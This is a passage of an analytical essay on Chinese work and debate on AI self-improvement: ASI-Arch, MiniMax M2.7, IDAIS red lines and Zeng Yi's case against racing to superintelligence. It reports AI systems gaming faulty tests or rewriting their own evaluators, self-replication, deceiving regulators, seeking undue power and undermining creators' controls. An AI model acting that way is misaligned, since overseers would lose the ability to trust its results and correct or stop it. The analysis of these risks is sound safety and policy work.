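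Several prominent people in China hold versions of this view but stress different parts of it. BAAI predicted that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026, as the field moved from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world. Andrew Yao thinks AI needs embodiment to understand the physical world but expects large models to remain the foundation for everything that follows. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks human intelligence truly lies in natural abilities such as emotion and language. His institute wants machines to learn among people, partly so they can acquire values from human examples.

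Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, gives the clearest argument for why AI might need a body. In his view, text contains only what people have already expressed, so a system that learns from text alone will eventually run out of new material. Contact with the physical world would keep supplying more. Wu then expects AI to build its own training infrastructure, improve its data pipelines and upgrade the design of its own models, which is the software loop. He treats the two loops as parts of one process, in which physical experience supplies the data and software redesigns the models.

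Little of this works yet. Alibaba and Ant Group have released models meant to control robots, and local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practise ordinary tasks. But people operate many of those robots by remote control, so the camps are as much a way to collect human demonstrations as a form of self-improvement.

### Why a body slows the loop, and why that suits China

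If a robot needs 30 seconds for each attempt at a task, 200 robots working around the clock would make 576,000 attempts a day and take almost five years to make a billion. Someone would also have to put the objects back and repair the robots. If the loop is meant to improve the body as well as the model, engineers have to design and manufacture new parts, which takes even longer. The robotics paper *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) cites surveys of self-evolving embodied AI in which memory, tasks, environment, body and model can all change, with a slow outer loop around the rest.

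The physical stage also doesn't remove the need for chips, because developers still have to train the brain and the world model, then retrain them on what the robots have learned. The embodied loop therefore has most of the software loop's costs, plus some of its own.

China's shortage of chips still makes the embodied loop attractive, because robots, factories and places to use robots matter more in it, and China is strong in these areas. A slow path would also give China time to improve its chips. Qian thinks sincere belief and government interest in robots also play a part. She is equally suspicious of Americans, whose theory of AGI makes chips decisive and so favors a country with plenty of chips and less manufacturing.

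In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang says that China would find it much harder than the United States to concentrate huge resources on a few firms, and that his company can't match the big platforms' spending on computing power. He describes the Chinese approach as "laying eggs along the way", meaning that each stage should produce something useful and profitable.

But in the same interview, he says that Z.ai has recently concentrated on coding, which he considers a general-purpose ability. His company is therefore working hard on the central skill of the software loop, even though he gave Qian her best description of the embodied loop. He also divides progress toward AGI into five levels: learning and compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. He puts today's models around the middle of self-learning. The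 last two levels are odd milestones for someone who otherwise prefers to define AGI by what a system can do, because nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness.

### An automated search in Shanghai

One of Qian's two main examples of the software loop comes from the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory. The institute claimed in September 2025 that an AI system had discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days. An architecture is the design of a network, as distinct from the parameters it learns during training. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes what is almost certainly the same system, called ASI-Arch. Most of the team work at the institute or at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

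They set it to work on linear attention. An ordinary Transformer compares each token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the work. Linear attention is a family of cheaper designs in which the work merely doubles. ASI-Arch looks for better ones in a cycle:

1. A language model in the role of researcher reads summaries of earlier designs, along with advice that the team distilled from about 100 human papers. It proposes a new design and writes the code.
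2. Automatic checks reject proposals that repeat an old idea or contain obvious faults, such as letting the network see the words it is supposed to predict.
3. The system trains a small network with the new design. If the program crashes, another agent reads the error log and repairs the code.
4. The system gives the design a score.
5. A further agent compares the result with closely related designs and records what seems to have helped, for use in the next round.

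The score is the average of three numbers:

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{judge}\right]$$

The first number measures how much better the new network predicts text than DeltaNet, a design by human researchers. The second measures how much better it does on a set of test questions. The function σ compresses large differences so that no single result dominates. The third number is a score between 0 and 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as novelty and elegance.

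ASI-Arch keeps the 50 best designs, takes one of the top ten as the parent of the next attempt, and shows the researcher model four others as examples. This search has a population of competing designs, unlike the training that Huang Tiejun compares to evolution, though the researcher model gives a reason for each change it makes.

The search covered 1,773 designs in very small networks of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 beat DeltaNet. The team tested about 150 of these in larger networks, where 105 achieved what they call state-of-the-art results. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters, still tiny by commercial standards. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The first stage took about half of that, or less than six GPU hours per design, even though each network learned from a billion tokens. With 200 chips, that stage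 would last about two days, which may be where the figure in Qian's article comes from.

The gains were real but small. Across 14 tests, DeltaNet averaged 51.04 per cent, Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, averaged 51.38, and the best of the new designs averaged 52.01. The best design therefore improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did, as the team claims, but its gain was still less than one percentage point, and differences this small can partly reflect luck in training. One of the five finalists scored lower than Mamba2. On six tests not used in the search, the finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.29 points.

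The system also depended heavily on earlier human work. Xu and colleagues used a language model to trace the source of each design idea, and it attributed 51.7 per cent of the ideas to the human literature. Among the 105 best designs, the share was 48.6 per cent.

The search automated part of AI research, but it wasn't recursive because it produced small experimental networks, not a better replacement for the language model that ran it. A follow-up, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), extends the method from architectures to preparing training data and designing training algorithms, so it covers more of what an AI company does. Each test still takes hours of training, so computing power limits how quickly the system can learn from its mistakes.

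### MiniMax and the 80 per cent claims

MiniMax, Qian's other example, claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code. iTiger's *MiniMax Unveils M2.5 Model* adds that the new model was handling 30 per cent of all the company's tasks by itself, including some in sales. Qian notes that other Chinese companies regard MiniMax as purely commercial, with no ambition to build AGI.

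Anthropic has since published a very similar number. The American company reported that its Claude models were writing over 80 per cent of its merged code as of May 2026, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026).

The two numbers show that writing code with AI has become normal practice in both countries, but they don't establish that MiniMax had caught up with Anthropic or was ahead. Each company reported its own number, and both sell coding models. Merged code has been accepted into a company's main software, while newly committed code may include work that someone later throws away. Neither number measures how hard the programming was or how much faster the company's research went. An engineer who writes 100 lines a day might now also ask AI for 1,000 lines of routine tests, which would put the AI share above 90 per cent even if she still made the important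 decisions.

MiniMax launched its next model, M2.7, on 18 March 2026 as its first to take part in its own development, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). Much of the self-evolution happens in the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. In one trial, M2.7 tried to improve another model's programming performance without human help. It studied failures, planned a change to the harness, rewrote the code, ran the tests, and kept or reversed the change. After more than 100 rounds, performance on the company's internal tests had risen by 30 per cent.

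The changes MiniMax lists are sensible engineering. M2.7 found better settings for how randomly the model chooses its words, wrote more specific instructions for the work, and added a check for agents stuck repeating themselves. None of these changes altered the model's parameters, so the system got more done without the model itself becoming more capable.

M2.7 also helped the company's researchers with experiments in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. A researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which then reviews the literature, prepares the data, launches the experiment, watches for problems and fixes the code. MiniMax estimates that the model does 30 to 50 per cent of this workflow, with people making the important decisions.

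To test what M2.7 could do alone, MiniMax entered it in 22 machine-learning competitions from a test set made by OpenAI. The model had 24 hours to improve its entries, and MiniMax repeated the trial three times. On average, M2.7 won medals in 66.6 per cent of the competitions, level with Google's Gemini 3.1 and behind two other American models, which reached 71.2 and 75.7 per cent. This is MiniMax's most useful figure because the tasks came from outside the company, although MiniMax ran the test itself.

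### Did the laboratories really avoid the name?

Qian claims that neither the Shanghai Innovation Institute nor MiniMax mentioned recursive self-improvement or its literal Chinese equivalent, 递归自我改进, but she doesn't accuse them of hiding anything. Automating programming is useful whatever a company thinks about AGI, so a laboratory can build much of the self-improvement loop without adopting the theory associated with it in California.

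She may be right about the announcements she cites if one searches only for that exact phrase. But she also quotes the institute calling its own system a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环), which is a fairly bold name for the same general idea. The current version of the ASI-Arch paper uses the phrase "AI-driven AI research" and describes systems that improve themselves with little human involvement. The team has revised the paper since 2025, so the original wording may have been different.

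MiniMax is a stronger counterexample. In its March announcement, it said that a model's ability to "recursively evolve its own harness" was critical. It also predicted that self-evolution would move gradually towards full autonomy, with AI coordinating data, training and evaluation "without human involvement". An analyst who looked only for the American phrase could miss this because MiniMax used the Chinese one, "self-evolution".

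Chinese researchers had good reasons to prefer the local term. In an essay translated by CSET, Zhu Songchun argued that the American story about AI creates a "confidence gap" by discouraging companies and investors elsewhere and drawing international capital to the United States. Someone who believes this will not want to tell the story in American terms. Others find talk of AGI a distraction. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts China's practical use of AI with an American interest in philosophical questions about superhuman existence, and Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, thinks bringing AI to everyone matters more.

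Yet Chinese researchers discussed AGI openly. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* records talks by leading researchers from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua and Z.ai held in Beijing in January 2026. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. Three months later he described a form of self-improvement at China's main AI conference, saying that a system should take a broad goal, break it into tasks, act, and use the results to keep refining its own behaviour.

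### Open talk in the later part of 2026

Since then, Chinese researchers have become much more direct. Luo Fuli, who leads the team behind Xiaomi's MiMo models, now estimates that AI will improve itself in one or two years, down from her earlier estimate of three to five. In June, a panel of four scientists discussed self-evolving AI and how it could coexist with humans.

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said that month in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* that the most important task is to build a lasting organisation in China based on AGI. He also said the country isn't doing enough frontier exploration. His complaint is a reason to be cautious about the announcements, because a laboratory can automate the steps of research and still have few new ideas to test.

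In July Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told employees that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term sales. His four technical priorities, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), were long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". He also called the study of how models reach their decisions a major direction for safety work. On 13 September the company said it would spend about 60 per cent of the net proceeds of a five-billion-dollar fundraising, or close to three billion dollars, on its next language models and its self-training system.

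In September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere published "The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement". The paper describes five stages, which CNA summarizes in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. At the lowest stage, AI follows improvement procedures that engineers designed. It then begins to choose how to improve itself, and later works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts after release. At the highest stage, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. Improvements must last beyond a single task and carry over to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one answer doesn't count.

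The researchers give no timetable. They expect progress through the stages to be fairly smooth in software engineering and harder in robotics and scientific discovery. This emphasis is the opposite of the embodied loop's, although it comes from institutions that Qian would have counted among the loop's supporters.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, thinks the larger ambition is "nonsense". He told Live Science, in *Could AI ever build itself?*, that programs have refined themselves through feedback for decades, and that a system can't improve recursively unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. No system described here does all of that. In one experiment the article mentions, an AI system worked on the training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds and made modest gains.

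But AI could be worrying without meeting his standard. People can go on making the chips while AI speeds up everything else, and that could still make progress much faster than people can manage. The Chinese researchers themselves raise the stronger objection, which is that the loop will slow down or stop if each round needs more computing power than it saves. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also told CNA that he thinks American companies are still several months ahead and have more computing power available.

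Qian's claim about silence no longer describes China in late 2026. Companies raise money for self-training systems, researchers put recursive self-improvement in the titles of their papers, and even Qiushi, the Party's leading theoretical journal, has published a warning about an intelligence explosion. Her account of a distinctively embodied road to AGI is also somewhat less convincing now, although she did acknowledge that Chinese laboratories had no single plan and that Z.ai already treated coding agents as central.

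Her practical advice has held up better. She told Western analysts to pay more attention to what laboratories can do than to the words they use. In early 2026 that meant noticing ambitious work that laboratories described modestly. Now it also means checking whether the work is as ambitious as the description, particularly when a company is asking investors for billions of dollars.

### What the "self-" words cover and what can go wrong

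Chen and colleagues sort 1,250 research papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the AI improves. The papers use terms such as self-refine, self-reward, self-play and self-evolve for very different things. The table applies Chen and colleagues' distinctions to the cases above and adds the main danger of each.

| What the AI changes | Example | How long the change lasts | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
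| Its answer | A chatbot rereads a draft and corrects it | Until the task ends | It may replace a right answer with a wrong one |
| Its harness | M2.7 rewrites its instructions and tools | Until someone removes it | A bad or malicious skill can persist and spread to other agents |
| Its parameters | A robot's model learns from the robot's own actions | As long as the model is in use | The model can reinforce its own errors or lose abilities |
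| Its evaluator | A system revises the rules that define success | As long as the rules apply | It may get higher marks without getting better |
| The research process | ASI-Arch designs and tests networks | It carries over into other systems | People may be unable to check the results, and errors can compound |

Revising an answer is the least dangerous form of self-improvement, and often the least effective. Without outside information, such as a test result or a reliable source, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

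Changes to the harness, such as the dozens of skills M2.7 built for itself, matter more because they accumulate. On one benchmark, skills written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. A worthless skill wastes time, but a harmful one can do more damage if many agents share the same library, because an attacker needs to compromise the library only once. Some researchers have also found agents becoming less safe as they change themselves, even without an attacker.

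Training on self-produced data can go wrong even when a computer can check every answer. In one study of coding models, performance rose and then collapsed during the same training run, sometimes almost to zero. The reward was accurate, so the training process itself caused the failure. This is relevant to Z.ai's plans and to robots, whose successes are usually harder to verify than a program's.

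Changing the evaluator is the most worrying case, because a system that can do so is like a student who can rewrite an examination and get full marks without learning anything. Chen and colleagues' main distinction is between bounded refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, and open-ended self-improvement, in which it can also change the standard. Nearly all the papers in the survey are about bounded refinement, and in most of them people still check the outcome.

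By that test, parts of the Chinese work are less bounded than they appear. A language model supplies a third of ASI-Arch's score, and its rating counts for relatively more late in the search, when the other two numbers have flattened out. Xu and colleagues did this deliberately to encourage more principled and varied designs, and they tested the finalists on ordinary benchmarks afterwards. MiniMax goes further, because its internal harness builds some of its own test sets and then changes itself in response. The company doesn't say who wrote the tests behind the 30 per cent gain, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain would hold up on independent tests.

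Yao Shunyu has complained that people in China like to game leaderboards, and has said that companies should build more realistic tests from actual use. Self-improvement makes this problem worse because a program that keeps whatever raises its score will exploit a faulty test for as long as it runs, whereas people get tired and usually know when they are gaming a benchmark. The program's next version may also inherit the trick. The September paper therefore calls for verified testing environments in which developers can confirm that an update is safe and useful before they release it.

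The new terms about recursion are used loosely too. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* observes that researchers on software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that change prompts, tools or memory while the model itself stays unchanged. The paper places its own robot system in the first three of the five stages, and counts a gain as self-improvement only if a comparison without the loop shows what the loop added. Few of the company announcements include such a comparison.

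The survey is a preprint, only one person checked its classification, and roughly one in seven of the papers added in a second search were only loosely relevant. It also leaves out work that companies keep private, which is a serious gap because the most advanced work happens there. Z.ai's "fully self-training" system could belong in any of the last three rows of the table. How dangerous it would be depends largely on who writes its tests and whether anyone can stop an update that passes them. Neither is clear from the fundraising plan or from Tang's letter, as TechNode reported it.

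## Joint statements and Zeng Yi's case against racing to superintelligence

Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Z.ai, the company that plans "fully self-training" AI, have both signed statements in favor of restricting AI systems that improve themselves. The statements came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin started the series in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. In October 2025 some of the same people signed a separate call to prohibit superintelligence.

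### Who signed

The names for the first four meetings come from the lists in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The lists differ slightly, and one omits Zhang Yaqin from the Venice meeting, which he helped to convene.

| Statement | Signatories from China |
| --- | --- |
| Oxford, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang (founding chairman of BAAI) |
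| Beijing, March 2024 | The four above, plus Xue Lan, Fu Ying (a former vice foreign minister), Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI), Yang Yaodong (Peking University), Zhang Peng (Z.ai), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Tian Suning (AsiaInfo) |
| Venice, September 2024 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Tang Jie (Z.ai), He Tianxing (Tsinghua), Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) |
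| Shanghai, July 2025 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Tian Tian, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Xu Wei (Tsinghua), Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Laboratory), Pan Xudong and Gao Qiqi (Fudan), Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Wei Kai and Hu Naying (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology), Brian Tse (Concordia AI) |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025 | Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, at least |
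| London, April 2026 | Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, at least |

The 44 signatures from China at the first four meetings came from only 25 people. Four Chinese AI companies had at least one signatory, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax had none. Few people from the large American companies signed either. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and an adviser to xAI signed in Shanghai, but nobody from OpenAI or Google did.

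### Oxford: registration and shutdown

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The scientists released their statement on 31 October 2023, the day before Britain opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023); CHAI is Russell's research centre. They made four main demands:

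- Governments should require people to register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives.
- Independent auditors should check the safety and information security of the most advanced models.
- Governments should define red lines, and if an AI system crosses one, its operators should shut it down immediately, along with every copy.
- Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development on safety, and governments should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

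Some press reports gave the last figure as 30 per cent.

The Chinese version is slightly stronger than the English one. In English, the signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". In Chinese, they wrote 将 ("will") instead of "may". The English version asks developers to satisfy regulators that their systems won't cross the red lines. The Chinese version adds that developers must do this to get the regulators' approval, which sounds more like licensing. These differences may just be a translator's choices, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if Chinese scientists saved their warnings for foreigners.

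The signatories didn't name any red lines or say how capable a model had to be before its makers must register it. Their shutdown demand is also impractical for open-weight models, which now include most of the leading Chinese ones. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can find and delete every copy.

### Beijing: five red lines

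The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with BAAI as a host, and here the scientists said what the red lines were. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

1. No AI system should be capable of copying or improving itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers exact copies as well as new systems that are at least about as capable.
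2. No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
3. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

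The other lines depend on the fifth, because developers can rely on tests only if a system behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Three of the lines are strict because they concern what a system *can* do, even if it never does it. A model that could copy itself to another computer would cross the first line even if it had never tried, which is why researchers at Fudan and Shanghai AI Laboratory have since tested models for that ability.

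The wording is open to wide interpretation because the signatories didn't say how much power is undue, how large a financial loss is serious, or how often a system must deceive people before the deception counts as consistent.

The first line matters most for the Chinese work on self-evolution. The Shanghai search for new architectures doesn't cross it, because the small networks it produced were much less capable than the language model that designed them. A system that trained its own successor would be a harder case, because an engineer who only approved the training run might not have assisted with the improvement. Zhang Peng signed this line as head of Z.ai, which is now raising money for self-training. He could reasonably reply that people at Z.ai still take part in every step. But MiniMax's stated goal of coordinating data, training and evaluation without human involvement would be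 hard to reconcile with the line, unless "assistance" is defined very loosely.

The scientists proposed one fairly concrete way to enforce safety rules. Countries would write their own rules to a common standard, an international audit would check those rules, and a country that failed would lose access to global markets. This might work on a small country whose companies need foreign customers, but it may work less well on the United States and China, which have huge markets of their own and are the two countries it is most important to bind.

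On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The organisers had an incentive to report enthusiasm, and expressing it did not commit the officials to anything.

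### Venice: who has to prove what

In September 2024 the scientists turned from what AI must not do to how to check that it doesn't do it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for an international body where national safety authorities would agree on registration, incident reports and emergency plans. It also called for warning thresholds below the red lines. Once a model passed a threshold, its developer would need a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The scientists considered tests insufficient because tests give only a rough understanding of a model.

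Followed literally, this demand in the Venice plan would work as a ban on releasing the most dangerous models until scientists knew how to control them. In the same statement, the signatories admitted that the science needed to control very advanced AI doesn't exist yet. If a developer must prove that such a system is safe before deploying it, and nobody knows how, the developer can't deploy it.

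The signatories acknowledged that ways for one state to verify another's claims still had to be developed. They wanted new funds to pay for this research and listed possible methods, including outside audits, records kept by software and monitoring devices built into AI chips. They did not address a political difficulty with the chip idea. American companies design most of the best AI chips, so Beijing would have to trust monitoring hardware from its main rival, or Washington would have to trust a Chinese replacement.

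The scientists weakened their demand for funding. In 2023 and again in Beijing, they had asked for a third of research budgets. In Venice they asked for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research, without giving a number.

### Shanghai and London: present dangers

When the group met in Shanghai in July 2025, its members wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the earlier statements had treated the risks as largely in the future. The signatories called for safety assurance from developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and global, verifiable red lines on behaviour.

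The word "behaviour" changes the Beijing idea by restricting what a system does rather than what it is able to do. Inspectors can check what a system has done more easily than everything it could do, so countries may find such a rule easier to agree on. But it gives less warning, because it might only catch a system after it has launched a cyberattack, whereas a ban on the ability to launch one applies before any attack.

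Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and others also met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, and Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology. Chen talked about building a global framework for AI governance. The official accounts don't reveal which risks anyone discussed.

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, and its statement focuses on a different danger, AI-driven attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in both languages. The signatories expected that within a year, criminals and other groups with very few resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have had. They thought some damage was already likely. They expected the same to happen more slowly in biology, where AI systems had gone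 in two years from scoring well below PhD-level experts to beating them at tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The statement mentions loss of control only as one of the risks that may come later.

The signatories asked governments and developers to set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. A model above the threshold would need testing before release, and its makers might have to delay the release. The signatories wanted a legal agreement rather than voluntary promises alone, and said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Tsinghua University was happy to publicise this, both in Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) and in the longer Tsinghua AIR account.

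Their position on open-weight models had also become more realistic. In 2023 they wanted to shut down every copy of a dangerous model. In London they accepted that releasing an open-weight model is irreversible, and asked developers to wait before releasing one and to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from its training data. They conceded that filtering would only slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. Chinese companies could meet this demand without giving up open models, though it would slow them down somewhat.

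A mistake in the London text suggests that nobody should rely on its figures. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions for the money and tens of millions for the lives.

### A call to prohibit superintelligence

None of the IDAIS statements asked for a ban on superintelligence itself. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published a call for one. In a single sentence, quoted in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that people can build it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

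Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed. The Future of Life Institute collected almost 65,000 signatures within weeks. It also names Peng Zhang, an AI company executive who may well be Zhang Peng of Z.ai, though the name is common.

A single sentence is easy to sign because it doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or when ordinary work on better models becomes the development of superintelligence. The first condition requires someone to decide when scientists agree, and whether a determined minority could block agreement indefinitely. The second is especially hard to apply in China, where people can't vote a government out and the state controls the press, so it's unclear how anyone would tell public support from official support.

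This call is closer to the Venice statement than the word "prohibition" suggests, because both require builders to show that a system is safe before they go ahead. The Venice statement applied this requirement to each developer for each model above a threshold, while the October 2025 call applied it to the whole field and gave the public a say.

Over the series, the signatories also clearly came to feel they had less time than they had thought, though the dangers they described varied somewhat. In 2023 they placed the existential risk "in the coming decades". In Beijing they placed it within our lifetimes, and in Venice they said catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time". In Shanghai they said some systems were already undermining their makers' controls.

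### Zeng Yi's argument

Zeng Yi signed the first three IDAIS statements and, like Huang Tiejun, the 2023 pause letter. He gave his own reasons for going slowly in February 2026, in an interview with a commentator from the *People's Daily*, which appeared in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). The interviewer's starting point was the call for a prohibition. Zeng's argument goes roughly like this:

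1. AGI is a tool that matches human intelligence. Superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and be more like a living thing, with its own consciousness and with thoughts that people often couldn't follow, so they would find it harder to control.
2. Nobody knows whether it would turn out "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent". Its abilities could turn even a small mismatch between its goals and human values into a catastrophe.
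3. The safety methods in use today will probably not work on it.
4. A catastrophe of this kind might be irreversible.
5. So it is better to slow down a bit and build a solid foundation for safety than to chase quick success.

Zeng's argument depends mostly on the third premise. He thinks developers can deal with familiar problems, such as leaks of private data and disinformation, by repeatedly attacking their own models, fixing the weaknesses and upgrading. He doubts that this will be enough in the long run. The standard way to give a language model human values is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Zeng expects this method to fail with superintelligence. He doesn't explain why in the published excerpts, but the usual reason is that people can't rate what they don't understand.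 For example, a person who can tell whether a chatbot was rude can't easily tell whether a million-page plan for the world economy contains a trap.

He proposes instead that AI should develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism of its own, so that it "evolves from being ethically compliant to having morality". He calls this an ideal vision, and it is the weakest part of his case. If people can't judge a superintelligence's plans, they will also struggle to judge whether its altruism is real. And a machine with its own moral judgement might decide that people are wrong and refuse to obey them. This is close to Zhang Bo's worry that intelligence and control conflict.

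Zeng could drop consciousness from his definition of superintelligence, his first premise, without weakening the rest of his argument. Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that it would be conscious, and a system could pursue a harmful goal very competently without feeling anything. His sharp distinction between AGI and superintelligence is also doubtful, because an AGI able to do AI research could help to build superintelligence. A policy that treats AGI as a welcome tool and superintelligence as a dangerous living thing therefore needs to cover the transition from one to the other.

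Besides a slower pace, Zeng wants developers to keep their guardrails even when these make a model less capable. He also wants countries with advanced AI to prevent reckless work on superintelligence while there are no rules for it, and the world to have an effective institution to coordinate AI governance. In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he proposed "human redlines" alongside those for AI, because people can cause a catastrophe by giving up meaningful control.

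His request to slow down "a bit" doesn't fit well with what he told the United Nations Security Council in 2023. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as saying that people had not given superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that doing so might take decades. (MIRI, an American research group, wants a halt to superintelligence and chose its quotations to show that China would cooperate.) If superintelligence must wait until that work is done, and the work takes decades, Zeng is asking for a very long delay. He may have softened the wording for a newspaper audience, or he may now be more hopeful about the research. Anyone turning his argument into policy would have to ask him how long a delay he meant.

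### Objections to going slowly

The most practical objection is that nobody can verify a pause. Zeng doesn't answer this in his interview. He points to the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI that the United Nations set up in 2025, but neither can inspect a laboratory or order a company to stop. The Venice statement, which he signed, is more helpful because it treats verification as an unsolved problem and calls for funding to solve it.

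How bad the problem is depends on what countries agree to pause. Training a leading model requires a large data centre full of scarce chips, which governments can find. Research on better methods is far easier to hide. A cluster of 1,000 chips could have finished the whole Shanghai search for architectures in a day. An agreement might therefore stop the biggest training runs while methods kept improving, and progress could be very fast once the pause ended.

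Other critics point to the benefits that people would lose, such as new medicines. Zeng can partly answer them because he sees broad uses for AGI and wants to hold back only superintelligence. He also thinks some losses are worth accepting to avoid an irreversible one. Whether he is right depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. To use invented numbers, if superintelligence would save a million lives a year, a ten-year delay would mean ten million more deaths. If the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people alive today and would clearly be worthwhile. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would save eight million, which is not enough unless future generations count too. A slowdown would not be worthwhile, even to someone who shares all of Zeng's fears, if developers used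 it to make their models more capable.

The objection that worries governments most is that rivals would carry on. Zeng accepts part of it. He says that building the first superintelligence might not need international cooperation, but that making it safe for everyone would. This is a good reason for a rival to want an agreement, but not to stop alone, because a country that stops while the other continues still faces the danger and loses its influence over the result.

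The reply would be much stronger if both governments believed his third premise. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing. But a government that thinks its own engineers will probably be able to control it sees a large prize and a risk shared with everyone else. Persuading Washington and Beijing that the control problem is unsolved may therefore do more to slow a race than appeals to cooperation, and scientists are fairly well placed to make that case.

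### The Sanders panel

Zeng and Xue Lan tried to do this on 29 April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a roughly 75-minute panel at the US Capitol on the existential threat of AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal also took part, and the Chinese speakers joined online. Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG (2026), dates the event to 30 April, probably because it was already the next morning in Beijing.

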